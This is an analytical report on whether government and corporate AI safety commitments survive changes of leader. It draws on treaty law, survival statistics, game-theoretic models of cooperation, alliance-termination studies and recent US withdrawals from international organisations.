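# How Long AI Commitments Last After the Leaders Who Signed Them Leave

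## What it means for a commitment to outlast its signer

Since 2023, heads of government have publicly promised to cooperate on AI safety, and chief executives have promised that their companies will test their models and publish their safety rules. In this report, a commitment is any such promise, whether or not it has legal force, and its signer is the leader who makes it for a state or a company. Most signers will leave office while their commitments are still supposed to hold. A succession occurs when another person replaces a signer in the same office.

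Several of the leaders who endorsed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI have since left office. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk-yeol, and Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, co-hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024, as MLex reported in *AI Seoul Summit participants adopt Seoul Declaration, pledge commitment to responsible AI* (2024). In the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), leaders representing ten countries and the European Union affirmed a "common dedication to fostering international cooperation and dialogue" on AI. Sunak's party lost a general election within seven weeks of the summit. South Korea's Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, and by the end of that year the United States, Canada, Germany and Japan also had new leaders. The declaration is still on the British government's website, under a notice that it dates from the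 Sunak government, but it is unclear what, if anything, it requires of the successors. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 raises the same question. So will the White House Accord, the voluntary safety agreement that President Trump and six technology executives signed on September 29, 2026, when Trump's term ends in January 2029.

### What the law carries over

Formally, a change of leader does not alter a state's treaty obligations. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement that sets out the general rules, makes the state the party, and a leader's signature only expresses the state's consent. Article 26 requires the parties to perform every treaty in force in good faith. Under Article 27, a party "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law" to justify not performing a treaty, so a new parliament cannot remove the duty by passing a law. Article 42 allows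 a party to leave only under the treaty's own terms or on grounds in the Convention. The United States never ratified the Convention but accepts much of it as customary law.

The rule holds even when the earlier government came to power by force. Lawyers usually cite the arbitration in *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims* (1923), better known as the Tinoco case. Federico Tinoco overthrew Costa Rica's government in 1917 and ruled until 1919. The restored government then annulled his contracts, including an oil concession that had passed to a British company, and Britain objected. The arbitrator, US Chief Justice William Howard Taft, relied on the principle that a state answers for "engagements entered into by governments that have ceased to exist", but he decided largely against the British companies on the particular facts.

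The result is similar in company law. A company is a legal person separate from its owners and managers, a point the House of Lords settled for English law in 1897 in a case about Aron Salomon's boot business. A chief executive who signs a contract with proper authority binds the company, and the company remains bound when a new chief executive takes over.

The legal rules that keep commitments in force after a signer leaves protect treaties and contracts, and most AI promises are neither. The Seoul Declaration is nonbinding, so it creates political expectations but no legal duty for a successor to inherit. A company's published pledge usually has no counterparty who could sue to enforce it.

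Even where a binding treaty exists, a successor inherits any right to leave it as well as the duty to perform it. The International Law Commission (1966), in its commentary on the *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties*, which became the basis for the Vienna Convention, observed that most modern treaties run for short periods, renew for fixed terms with a right to leave at the end of each, or allow a party to leave on notice. Under other treaties, a state may plead a fundamental change of circumstances only if nobody foresaw the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of its consent, and the change radically transforms what it still has to do. Some members of the Commission wanted to add that a government's change of policy could never qualify. Others pointed to military alliances, where a radical realignment might make the treaty unwelcome to both sides. The Commission left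 the sentence out because it believed the strict definition would already exclude abuse, but it acknowledged that no general system of compulsory courts exists to police such claims. A successor who stops performing may therefore be in breach for years without any judge ruling on it.

### How commitments end

Formal exit is the most visible way for a commitment to end. A party announces that it is leaving, often with a notice period, and its duty lapses. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a whole class of missiles, had no end date. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed AI treaty with commentary, notes that the United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in 2019, citing Russian non-compliance, and that Russia announced in 2025 that it would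 no longer abide by it either.

An agreement with an expiry date lapses on that date, without any announcement, unless somebody renews it. A successor can therefore end the commitment by doing nothing, whereas ending one without an expiry date usually requires action.

The parties may also replace one text with another. The same proposal cites the 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which the 1994 Marrakesh agreement superseded. Marrakesh kept the old trade rules and created the World Trade Organization to run them. A researcher who recorded the 1947 agreement as ended would miss that its rules continued, so each replacement text needs to be checked for the original duty. If the new text keeps that duty, the commitment has survived.

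Neglect leaves a commitment's text unchanged while meetings stop, staff move on and the money goes elsewhere. In a domestic example, *Hungary and AI* (2025), a comparison of Hungarian and Singaporean policy, reports that Hungary's AI Coalition of public bodies, academics and companies has shown no visible activity for many years, and that frequent turnover had weakened the country's AI strategy. Neglect has very little effect under international law. The International Law Commission considered making disuse a separate ground for ending a treaty and decided against it. In its view, disuse ends a treaty only when the parties' conduct shows that all of them consent to abandon it, so the treaty stands if one government ignores it and the others object.

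### Survival in text and survival in practice

Because a commitment can be neglected without being formally ended, its survival has to be measured in two ways. It survives in text while it still formally stands, and in practice while it still changes what the parties do. The best evidence on how much the two can differ concerns international organisations. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, sorted 70 economic organisations that each aimed for free trade among their members into three groups for the years 1948 to 2013.

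The classification depended on whether an organisation still functioned, according to a standard directory, the *Yearbook of International Organizations*, and whether its members traded with one another at least as much as a gravity model predicts. A gravity model estimates trade from the size of two economies, the distance between them and ties such as a common language. An organisation was alive if it met at least once a year and passed the trade check, a "zombie" if it kept up some activity but trade fell short, and dead if the directory omitted it or listed it as inactive. About 52% were alive, nearly 38% were zombies and about 10% were dead. Counting only whether the organisations still existed would have put the survival rate at 90% or more.

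Such a count misses periods of inactivity. One well-known dataset records the Arab Maghreb Union, a North African trade body, as "1" throughout, although the union went dormant four months after its founding, held its last meetings in 1994, failed to revive itself at a summit in 2001, and did not meet in full again until 2012.

Gray acknowledges that trade is a rough test. It misses organisations that found other work, such as the Economic Community of West African States, which achieved little on trade and then built what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system. The percentages also do not transfer directly to AI declarations, because Gray studied bodies with offices, staff and budgets. She notes that bare treaties need different criteria because keeping them in place takes no resources. If the same is true of a declaration, its survival is weak evidence that anybody is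 acting on it. A better test is to check whether an act the commitment calls for, such as holding a yearly meeting or publishing a test result, still happens.

Gray's study also found that organisations were more likely to be alive if their secretariats had real autonomy and sat in cities where good staff would want to live. Age had no clear association with becoming a zombie or dying once Gray allowed for the other factors. The zombie state is not always final. In *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, a later policy brief for the United Nations University, Gray (2026) argues that an organisation which merely keeps meeting can preserve its legal authority and institutional memory until political conditions improve. A commitment that survives only in text therefore has some value, because a later leader can revive it.

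### Measuring survival

*Death of international organizations* reports that more than a third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 have died, a much larger share than Gray's 10%. The two figures do not conflict, because the larger one covers two centuries and organisations of every kind. Comparing them requires a death rate for each, since a share of deaths means little without the period over which they happened.

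Medical statisticians worked out the necessary tools for following patients, and Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, give the standard definitions. The survival probability, S(t), is the chance that a subject lasts from a starting point to time t. For a commitment the starting point is normally the signature. The hazard is the rate at which the event strikes those who have lasted so far. Counted in whole years it becomes the yearly loss rate, the chance that a commitment still alive at the start of a year ends during it. If that rate, h, stays the same every year, then

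S(t) = (1 − h)^t

and the half-life, the time by which half of the commitments have ended, is ln(0.5) / ln(1 − h). With a yearly loss rate of 5%, 95 of every 100 commitments are left after one year and about 90 after two. The half-life is −0.693 / −0.0513, or about 13.5 years.

| Yearly loss rate | Still alive after 4 years | Still alive after 8 years | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 92% | 85% | 34.3 years |
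| 5% | 81% | 66% | 13.5 years |
| 10% | 66% | 43% | 6.6 years |
| 20% | 41% | 17% | 3.1 years |

Four and eight years are one and two US presidential terms. Differences that look small from year to year become large over that span.

The constant rate is a simplification. Clark and colleagues describe risks that change over time, such as the falling risk for patients recovering from surgery. In their data on 825 women with ovarian cancer, about a third died within a year of diagnosis, and the risk fell afterwards. The risk of a commitment ending could well fall in the same way, or jump whenever a new leader arrives. When the rate varies, the chance that a commitment lasts several years is the product of its survival chances for each year.

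The other complication is that many commitments are still in force when a study ends, so their final lifespans are unknown. Statisticians call such cases censored. Suppose that, of ten agreements, one ends in its second year, another ends in its fifth, four last beyond the fifth, and four are so recent that they have been observed for only three years. Averaging the two that ended gives a lifespan of three and a half years, which is far too short because it ignores every survivor. Reporting that eight of the ten survived five years is too generous, because nobody yet knows whether the four recent ones will last that long. The usual remedy, the Kaplan–Meier method, counts each case only for as long as it was observed. Nine of the ten agreements survived the second year. Five were still under observation in the fifth, and four of those survived it. The estimated chance of surviving five years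 is therefore 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

Censoring matters a great deal for AI because most of the commitments date from 2023 or later. The oldest of these have run for about three years, so a low count of formal endings so far is weak evidence about the next ten years.

The method also assumes that cases which drop out of view are no more likely to fail than those which stay. Clark and colleagues give the example of patients who leave a trial because the drug is making them ill; treating them as ordinary censored cases would bias the result. Neglected commitments raise the same problem, because a party that stops keeping a promise tends to stop reporting on it too. If a researcher treats that silence as ordinary missing data, commitments will appear to last longer than they do. The date a commitment lapsed is also uncertain, since researchers can usually establish only that it fell between the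 last sign of activity and the first time somebody checked.

### Losses that succession causes

Commitments also end under the leaders who signed them, so the effect of a succession is the losses after a change of leader minus the losses that would have occurred over the same period without one. Suppose, using invented rates, that 3% of the remaining commitments of some type end in an ordinary year and 15% end in the first year after a succession. Over eight years with one succession, 0.97^7 × 0.85, or 69%, survive. Under one leader throughout, 0.97^8, or 78%, would survive. Of the 31 in every 100 that ended, about 22 would have ended anyway, and the succession accounts for the other nine or ten. In this example, blaming every loss on the new leader would overstate the effect about threefold.

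In real cases, nobody can observe what would have happened to a commitment if the leader had stayed. The INF Treaty outlasted Ronald Reagan, who signed it for the United States, and the next four presidents. The Obama administration publicly accused Russia of violating it in 2014 but stayed in. The Trump administration made a similar accusation and left. The succession may have ended the treaty, since the two administrations had much the same complaint but made different decisions. Alternatively, Russia's conduct may have been weakening the treaty, and the United States might have left a few years later even under a third Obama term. A single case cannot show which explanation is right. With many cases, a researcher can compare the yearly loss rate just after successions with the rate in other years, for commitments of similar type and age.

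That comparison can mislead because wars and economic crises can bring down a government and a commitment together, and the new leader then gets the blame for what the crisis did. A change of government can also coincide with a commitment's revival. When the Arab Maghreb Union met in full in 2012 after its eighteen-year gap, the Arab Spring had just replaced the governments of two of its five members, Tunisia and Libya. The timing does not prove that the new leaders revived it, but a count of only the commitments that successors drop would leave such a case out.

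## Why a new government keeps or drops an inherited promise

Whether a new leader keeps, renegotiates or drops an inherited promise depends largely on how other countries would respond to a breach, and on whether the new leader answers to the same groups at home as the old one did. Theorists have mostly studied the response from abroad, while the statistical evidence is mostly about the groups at home. That evidence comes from military alliances and international organisations, which have existed long enough for researchers to observe many changes of leader.

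### Punishing the leader instead of the country

Courts can seldom enforce a state's promises, so political scientists usually explain cooperation by what a state would lose later if it cheated. In the standard account, its partners would stop cooperating with it no matter who governed. McGillivray and Smith, in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments* (2000), modeled punishment aimed at the leader instead. In their model, other governments refuse to cooperate with a leader who has cheated, but they do not hold the cheating against a successor.

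Their example is Jordan. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan because King Hussein had refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. Hussein died in February 1999, and his neighbours quickly offered money and trade to the new government, although his son Abdullah had changed little or nothing of substance. The case fits the model but is weak evidence on its own, because the Gulf states may simply have wanted a stable Jordan during the handover.

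A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how the threat works. Suppose two governments have agreed not to build a weapon, and in each round each one either keeps the agreement or cheats. If both keep it, each gets 3 points. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If both cheat, each gets 1. If there were only one round, both would cheat, because cheating earns more points whatever the other side does.

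Now suppose they meet again and again, and each cooperates until the other cheats and never afterwards. Let w, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a leader puts on the next round compared with this one. Keeping the agreement is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − w). Cheating brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + w/(1 − w). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when

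w ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

The numerator is the payoff from cheating minus the payoff from cooperating, and the denominator is the payoff from cheating minus the payoff after cooperation breaks down.

Leaders who care only about results while in office discount the future further because they might lose office. A leader with a patience of 0.9 and a 75% chance of still being in office next round gives that round an effective weight of 0.9 × 0.75, or 0.675. This is above the 0.5 needed for cooperation, so the leader cooperates. Keeping the agreement is worth about 9.2 and cheating about 7.1.

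If the prize for cheating rises to 9 for one round, the threshold becomes (9 − 3)/(9 − 1), or 0.75. Cheating is now worth about 11.1, so the same leader cheats, even though neither the leader's character nor the agreement has changed.

| Chance of staying in office | Weight on the next round | Prize of 5 (threshold 0.5) | Prize of 9 (threshold 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.855 | Keeps | Keeps |
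| 75% | 0.675 | Keeps | Cheats |
| 50% | 0.45 | Cheats | Cheats |
| 0% | 0 | Cheats | Cheats |

McGillivray and Smith's own version adds citizens who can dismiss their leader. If partners stop cooperating with a particular leader, citizens can restore cooperation by replacing that leader. With the payoffs above, this gives them an extra 2 in every later round. Citizens who weight each round at 0.9 times the one before would value that gain at 18 in total, so they would dismiss a leader who cheated if they lost less than 18 by doing so.

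A leader who expects to be dismissed for breaking a promise also stands to lose the office. If holding office is worth 10 a round, the threshold for cooperation falls from 0.5 to 2/(2 + 10), or about 0.17. Even when the prize for breaking the promise is 9, the threshold is only 6/(6 + 10), or 0.375, so the leader with a weight of 0.675 cooperates again. This version assumes that former leaders still share in their country's later gains. In the model, voters dismiss the leader even if they wanted the breach, because doing so restores cooperation.

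The benefit appears only if both countries can easily remove their leaders. Otherwise, the threshold returns to 0.5, or to 0.75 with the larger prize. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* extends the argument to partners that observe each other imperfectly and can cooperate to different degrees. It concludes that easily replaced leaders can commit to deeper and more reliable cooperation.

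The model is hard to test directly, as McGillivray and Smith acknowledge, because leaders who fear dismissal will rarely cheat. They suggest one possible instance, John Major's withdrawal of Britain from the European Exchange Rate Mechanism, a system for limiting currency movements, in September 1992. Support for his party fell by about 15 percent even though the economy then did well. But voters could equally have been punishing the government for looking incompetent, rather than trying to restore trust abroad.

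### Final terms and technology races

The US Constitution bars a president who has won two elections from running again, so a second-term president eventually has no chance of staying in office and can no longer be threatened with dismissal. In the game, such a leader cheats in the last round. The partner expects this and has no reason to cooperate in that round either, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Taken literally, the game implies that a fixed departure date prevents cooperation from the start.

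Real presidents in their last term also care about their party and their reputation in history, and officials and legislators limit what they can do, so the literal result is an extreme case. It still suggests that an agreement can be at risk in the new leader's first months and also in the old leader's last months, which a study of successions might easily leave out.

In the basic model, a new leader who has the predecessor's payoffs and patience will cooperate, whether or not the predecessor did, and nobody needs to sign again. An inherited promise fails in the model when the successor values the outcomes differently or expects a shorter stay in office.

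A technology race can change the payoffs even without a change of leader. A government that secretly continues developing a system while its partner pauses may gain a large lead, which raises the prize for cheating. The lead may also weaken the punishment. If the partner can no longer do much harm, the cheat's payoff after cooperation breaks down rises, say from 1 to 2. With a prize of 9, the threshold is then 6/7, or about 0.86, and even the leader with a 95% chance of staying in office falls just short of it.

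Shared fear of the race lowers the threshold. If both leaders believe that uncontrolled competition would be disastrous, the payoff after breakdown might be −3. With a prize of 9, the threshold is then 6/12, or 0.5, and the leader with a weight of 0.675 keeps the agreement. A successor who thinks the danger is exaggerated faces a higher threshold under the same text. A change in a leader's beliefs about the risk could therefore damage an AI agreement as much as a change in the leader's interests.

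### Whether the country carries the blame

The rival view is that reputation belongs to the state. Michael Tomz, who studied three centuries of government borrowing, found that lenders judged a country by its record of repayment. A new finance minister inherits that record, good or bad. On this view, a successor has two reasons to honour an old promise. A good record is worth protecting, and a breach would also hurt later governments, including those of the successor's own party.

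Scott Wolford's work on leadership turnover assumes the opposite, that rivals learn about individual leaders. When a leader leaves, what rivals learned no longer applies, so the successor has a reason to act tough early to build a reputation for resolve. A clean record can therefore make a new leader's first year more dangerous, although McGillivray and Smith treat a clean record as a chance to repair relations.

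Some evidence supports the state-level view. Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2015), in *Careful Commitments*, cite two earlier studies which found that states with a history of broken alliances were less likely to form new ones. *How International Reputation Matters* assigns its unreliability scores to states, and treats a single violation as more damaging to some states than to others. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, report that when a country leaves an organisation, investors and other governments see it as a less reliable partner.

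Partners can still trust one government more than the last, even if the country has a poor long-run record. After a breach, a successor can restore trust just by taking office if partners blame the previous leader. If they blame the country, the successor has to earn trust back, and a foreign government may reasonably ask for stronger guarantees in the next agreement.

### When the supporting coalition changes

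A leader's supporting coalition consists of the groups whose backing keeps that leader in office. If the coalition stays the same, a new leader may bring little change in policy. Mattes, Leeds and Matsumura (2016) built the CHISOLS dataset to separate these successions from ones that bring different groups to power. According to QoG's *Number of SOLS changes in the year*, an entry in a University of Gothenburg data catalogue, the coalition changes when a new leader relies on different groups to hold power than the predecessor did. The dataset covers 1919 to 2008 and, according to Rice University's *New data provides insight into foreign-policy changes during leadership transition* (2016), includes 169 countries and 2,412 leaders.

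The distinction matters for the leaders who endorsed the Seoul Declaration. Power moved between parties with different supporters when Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden and when Keir Starmer replaced Rishi Sunak. When Mark Carney replaced Justin Trudeau in Canada, the Liberal Party stayed in office. Counting all three as the same kind of succession would hide this difference.

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, applied the idea to two-country military alliances between 1919 and 2001, looking at whether states ended them before their scheduled date. They found that early terminations were more common in non-democracies after a change in the leader's supporting coalition, but found no effect in democracies.

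That result is surprising because democracies change leaders often, so one might expect their promises to be short-lived. The usual explanation is that democratic institutions slow change down. Legislatures and courts make sudden reversals hard, and parties that need centrist votes cannot govern only for their core supporters. In a dictatorship, a new ruling group can reverse policy soon after taking over.

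*Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) followed 304 two-country alliances formed between 1816 and 1989. By the end of 2001, 105 had ended in violation, 75 had ended because the partners replaced them with new obligations, 47 had run their agreed course and 33 had ended when a member lost its independence. The other 44 were still in force or had continued under a new text with the same main obligations. The violated alliances had lasted 8.8 years on average, slightly longer than the 7.9 years of those that were fulfilled, so the length of an alliance is a poor guide to its reliability.

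Their statistical models cover 3,878 alliance-years, meaning one alliance observed for one year. The 105 violations therefore amount to a yearly loss rate of about 2.7%, or about 4.6% if the 75 renegotiations are included. Both rates are rough because the models leave out a few alliances with missing data.

Leeds and Savun estimated that the risk of an alliance ending early, by violation or renegotiation, was 53% higher if either member's political institutions had changed significantly since signing. That would raise a yearly rate of 4.6% to about 7%, leaving 75 of every 100 alliances after four years instead of 83. The risk was 88% higher if either member's share of international power had changed by more than 10%. It was 62% higher after a fall in outside threat, but that estimate lost statistical significance when the researchers changed the cut-off for what counts as a fall.

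The institutional measure records a shift of at least two points on a scale of how democratic or autocratic a country is. It captures revolutions, coups and transitions to democracy but not ordinary elections, so it does not measure succession. The largest estimate is a 226% rise when a member forms a new outside alliance. Leeds and Savun point out that the causation probably runs partly the other way, since states that want to leave one alliance look for another.

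The Soviet government renounced all of Russia's alliances in 1917, but in 1991 the Russian government undertook to continue all of the Soviet Union's international agreements. Leeds and Savun counted an alliance as ended by a change of regime only when the new government explicitly said so, and they accepted governments' own statements that an alliance was still in force. Kenya, for example, took no active part in the 1977–78 war between Ethiopia and Somalia, yet its defence pact with Ethiopia counts as continuing because both countries reaffirmed it afterwards. Leeds and Savun's figures therefore show whether alliances survived on paper more than whether they survived in practice.

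In the same study, the risk of violation was 55% lower for alliances with democratic members. It was 62% lower where the agreement also covered other matters, such as trade or territory, and 59% lower where one member was a major power and the other was not. *Terminating Alliances*, the 2007 published version, has the same main findings: changes that reduce an alliance's value make a breach more likely, and democracy and links to other issues make it less likely. However, only 7% of the alliances, about 21, joined two democracies, which is a small sample for claims about democratic pairs.

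Leeds and Mattes (2022) widened the test to four areas in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*. When the supporting coalition changed, democracies generally kept their policies steadier than non-democracies did on alliances, votes at the UN General Assembly and economic sanctions. In trade, both kinds of government were more likely to change policy after such a change in coalition.

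It is unclear which of these areas AI commitments resemble. Trade policy creates visible winners and losers at home, and those groups lobby whoever takes office. Rules on testing or releasing AI models also impose costs on particular companies, so the trade result may be the better guide for many of these rules. An agreement between militaries to keep AI away from nuclear launch decisions costs companies little and looks more like an alliance commitment.

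A change of coalition can also help cooperation. *Sources of Leader Support and Interstate Rivalry* (2018), which uses the same data on leaders' supporters, found that a long-running rivalry became much more likely to end after the leader's base of support changed in one of the rival countries. The groups that had benefited from the rivalry, or been harmed little by it, no longer had the same influence.

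### How often allies keep their word in war

Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000), in *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, found that states honoured their alliances in war 74.5% of the time. Previous research had put the figure at about 25%, mostly because it asked only whether allies joined each other's wars. Leeds, Long and Mitchell read the treaties, many of which apply only to a named enemy or region, or do not require anybody to fight. They did not count a state as breaking its promise if it stayed out of a war its treaty did not cover.

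The 74.5% covers only alliances that were tested by a war, so it is much narrower than the chance that a state will keep its word, which is how it is often read. It leaves out alliances that succeeded by deterring every attack, and alliances that a new government cancelled in peacetime, even a year before the war. Attackers may also choose victims whose allies look unlikely to help, which would lower the measured rate. The figure has no unit of time, so it cannot serve as a yearly survival rate, and it does not separate leaders who signed an alliance from leaders who inherited one.

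It may also be out of date. Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann later extended the count to wars up to 2003 and found a rate of about half overall, but a much lower rate after 1945.

The revision from 25% to 74.5% shows why anyone judging whether a successor has kept an AI commitment needs to read exactly what the predecessor agreed to do and under what conditions. If governments only agree in a declaration to "work together", nearly any conduct will count as keeping the promise.

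### Democracies promise less

The most serious objection to the finding that democracies reliably keep their promises is that they may choose easier ones. Chiba and colleagues argue that democratic leaders take more care over what they sign because they expect serious political consequences at home for breaking their word. They found that among alliances signed between 1815 and 2003, those between democracies were more likely to require only consultation in a crisis, and their defence pacts were more likely to limit the conditions under which members had to fight.

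Alliance commitments are often limited. Of the alliances that require some military coordination against an adversary, 32% require only consultation. Among defence pacts, 45% apply only in specified circumstances. When the United States joined the Southeast Asian defence treaty of 1954, it confined its duty to fight to cases of communist aggression, so it would not have to help Pakistan in a war with India. In their 1912 understanding, Britain and France stated openly that neither had committed itself to fight, though their military staffs kept planning together.

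Democracies may have lower violation rates because breaking a promise has worse consequences for them, because their promises are easier to keep, or both. Leeds and Savun's models do not separate a promise to fight from a promise to consult, so part of their 55% could reflect softer wording.

The objection is strongest against the finding that coalition changes have no effect in democracies, since a loose agreement gives a new government little reason to leave. It is weaker against the same study's finding that agreements in non-democracies end early more often after such a change. Signers there do not know which group will replace them, and the wording of agreements signed years before does not easily explain the higher rate.

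The objection also assumes that leaders expect a breach to have consequences for them. Otherwise they would have no reason to choose their words so carefully. Chiba and colleagues conclude that the states most likely to be bound by an agreement are also the most selective about what they sign, which makes the binding effect hard to isolate but does not disprove it. The lower rate at which democracies break alliances would be a misleading guide, though, to an AI agreement that demanded the same from every party. A democracy that accepted a strict limit on AI training would be making an unusually hard promise, and the historical average for its softer promises would overstate the chance that this one would last.

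### Leaving international organisations

Membership of an international organisation is another promise that successors inherit. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas recorded 488 exits since 1914, including 387 voluntary withdrawals; the rest were suspensions. Worldwide, there have been three or four withdrawals a year, with no recent rise even though there are more organisations to leave. By some calculations, governments carry out only about one in ten of their threats to withdraw.

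A government that leaves an international organisation, or threatens to, is often trying to change its rules. In 2018 President Trump threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets terms for international mail. He won lower costs for the United States and cancelled the withdrawal before the waiting period ended. About half of the states that leave an organisation later return to it. A withdrawal under a new government can therefore open a negotiation, and treating it as permanent would overstate the loss.

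The strongest predictors of withdrawal are that a government's preferences have moved away from those of the other members and that the state's power is declining. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no systematic link between withdrawal and nationalist or populist leaders, who complain more but do not leave more often. Seung-Whan Choi's later analysis did find nationalism to be an important driver, so the question is not settled. If preferences drive withdrawal, a succession matters when it moves a government away from its partners, whether or not the new leader is a nationalist or populist.

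Countries rarely follow one another out of international organisations, but they are more likely to do so when a powerful state leaves. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries left by 2017. When founding members leave, the organisation is also more likely to cease to exist.

### The American exits of 2025 and 2026

US membership of the World Health Organization is a hard test of the claim that democracies keep a steady course. Trump gave notice in 2020 that the country would leave. Joe Biden cancelled the notice in January 2021, before it took effect. Trump gave notice again on returning to office in January 2025, and the United States left a year later. Two of these three changes of position followed a change in the coalition supporting the government, and Trump made the other during his first term.

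The United States has gone back and forth for even longer on UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. It left under Ronald Reagan, returned in 2003 under George W. Bush, left again in 2018 under Trump and returned in 2023 under Biden. In 2025 the second Trump administration announced a third exit, effective December 31, 2026. Party explains only part of this, since Bush reversed the decision of a fellow Republican. He cited reforms at the agency, and at the time he also wanted foreign support for the Iraq war.

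On January 7, 2026, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from a further 66 international bodies. *Exiting an international organization*, a Good Authority guide by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, counts only six of them as formal organisations, with a founding treaty, at least three member states and an independent secretariat. The six include small bodies such as the International Tropical Timber Organization. Many of the rest are forums, funds and programmes, and a few, such as the United Nations University, have no member states, so the United States has no membership to give up.

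Six exits are still a lot for the United States, which had previously left 18 formal organisations in about a century and never more than two in a year. If all six take effect, it will have given up nearly 7% of its roughly 90 memberships through one order. The administration kept its memberships in the organisations where the country has the most power, including the UN itself, NATO and the World Bank.

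These events fit the research on why states withdraw better than the research on democracies keeping their commitments. American preferences had moved away from those of other members on human rights, climate and arms control, as happened before earlier exits, and the American history with UNESCO fits the record of states rejoining organizations they left. The claim that democracies are steady looks weaker. It came from averages over many democracies, and most of the data ended by 2008. A country whose two parties disagree sharply about international cooperation, and whose president can order a withdrawal without a vote, may behave quite differently from the average.

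The alliance result has held up so far, since the United States has threatened to leave NATO but has not left. One reason may be that NATO is worth more to the country than a timber organisation. Another may be legal, because the Senate approved the North Atlantic Treaty and Congress has since acted to restrict withdrawal, which the next section covers. The Paris climate agreement, which the United States has left under Trump and rejoined under Biden, had no such protection.

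AI commitments are at the weaker end of this range. Good Authority's count of exits leaves out informal groups such as the G7, executive agreements, and treaties without a permanent headquarters. Nearly every AI commitment between governments takes one of these forms or an even looser one. A new government usually has no membership to resign or notice period to wait out, so there is no formal moment when partners or journalists would notice the change.

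### What this implies for the United States and China

An AI agreement between the United States and China would lack several of the features that have protected alliances. China is not a democracy, and both countries are major powers, so neither the 55% nor the 59% reduction in the risk of violation would clearly apply. The two governments could still link AI to other issues. If the agreement also covered chip exports or tariffs, a successor who dropped the AI part would put the rest at risk, although a trade dispute could then bring down the AI part too.

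The alliance evidence may also not apply to agreements between rivals. An agreement to hold back on AI would be closer to a non-aggression pact, in which each side promises to refrain from something, than to an alliance, whose members agree to act together against somebody else. Leeds and Savun excluded pure non-aggression pacts from their data because they believed different processes govern how long these last.

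China removed its presidential term limit in 2018. In the earlier example, a leader who is 95% sure of staying in office has a weight of 0.855 and would keep the agreement until the prize for cheating reached nearly 15. An American president in a final term has no such future to protect, so on this reasoning the unelected leader is more reliable as long as he stays in office.

McGillivray and Smith's full model points the other way, because its extra protection comes from citizens who can easily dismiss a leader who cheats. The protection depends on both leaders being easy to replace, and China's citizens can't easily dismiss theirs, so neither side gets it. Levine, Modica and Rustichini (2026), in *Cooperating Through Leaders*, reach a related result for two rival groups. Cooperation is assured when a common leader who cares about everybody's welfare moves last and can be punished adequately.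 Without such a leader, cooperation can still emerge with high probability if each group's own leader faces large penalties for breaking promises. The United States and China have no common leader, and it is hard to see who would penalise a Chinese leader other than rivals within the Communist Party.

Succession also poses different risks in the United States and China. American successions come on a known date and often bring a different supporting coalition to power, while Chinese successions are rare and hard to predict. A handover inside the same ruling group might change little, but judging by the alliance data, a non-democracy's commitments become more fragile when its supporting coalition changes. A long stable period under one leader would therefore be weak evidence of what will happen under the next.

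*Five questions on America's withdrawal from international organizations*, an interview published by IGCC, a University of California research institute, describes China and other autocracies as investing money, staff and diplomatic attention in international organisations while the United States gives up influence there. This is evidence that China has an interest in staying where it can shape the rules, but it does not show how a later Chinese leader would treat a costly limit on AI development.

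Either party can end a two-country agreement by leaving, whereas an organisation with many members can continue after one leaves. If each of the two parties had an independent 5% chance of dropping out in a given year, the agreement's yearly loss rate would be about 9.8%. Its chance of lasting eight years would be 44%, compared with 66% if only one party could drop out. The alliance rates above already cover both members, so they need no such adjustment.

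A change of leaders could also help, since the rivalry study links a new base of support to the end of long confrontations. If other governments punish the leader who broke an agreement rather than the whole country, new leaders could revive a neglected agreement without first settling who was at fault.

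## How the legal form of an agreement affects its survival

The contrast between NATO and the Paris climate agreement suggests that legal form can affect whether a commitment outlasts a change of president. A president usually has some choice about the form of a new agreement. The forms differ greatly in how many people must consent before a promise takes effect, but less in who can undo it.

### Who can make each promise and who can end it

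Under US law, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present. All other binding agreements with foreign states are executive agreements. Most of these are congressional-executive agreements, which need only a simple majority in each house of Congress. Congress sometimes votes on a finished text, as it did with the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993. Far more often, the president relies on a statute that authorises a class of agreements in advance. A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own constitutional powers, such as the power to recognise a foreign government, and needs no vote. International law treats all of these as binding treaties.

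A nonbinding agreement needs only the consent of the president or agency officials. An executive order is an instruction to the federal government, not an agreement, but presidents use these orders to carry out their international promises.

| Form, roughly from hardest to easiest to make | Who must consent | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two thirds of the senators present | In practice the president alone, unless a statute restricts withdrawal |
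| Congressional-executive agreement | The president and a majority of each house, before or after the negotiation | Probably the president alone, though scholars dispute this; only Congress can repeal a law that carries the agreement out |
| Sole executive agreement | The president, within the president's own powers | The president |
| Nonbinding agreement | The president or agency officials | The president or the agency, at any time |
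| Executive order | The president | Any later president, by a new order; Congress can also override it by statute |

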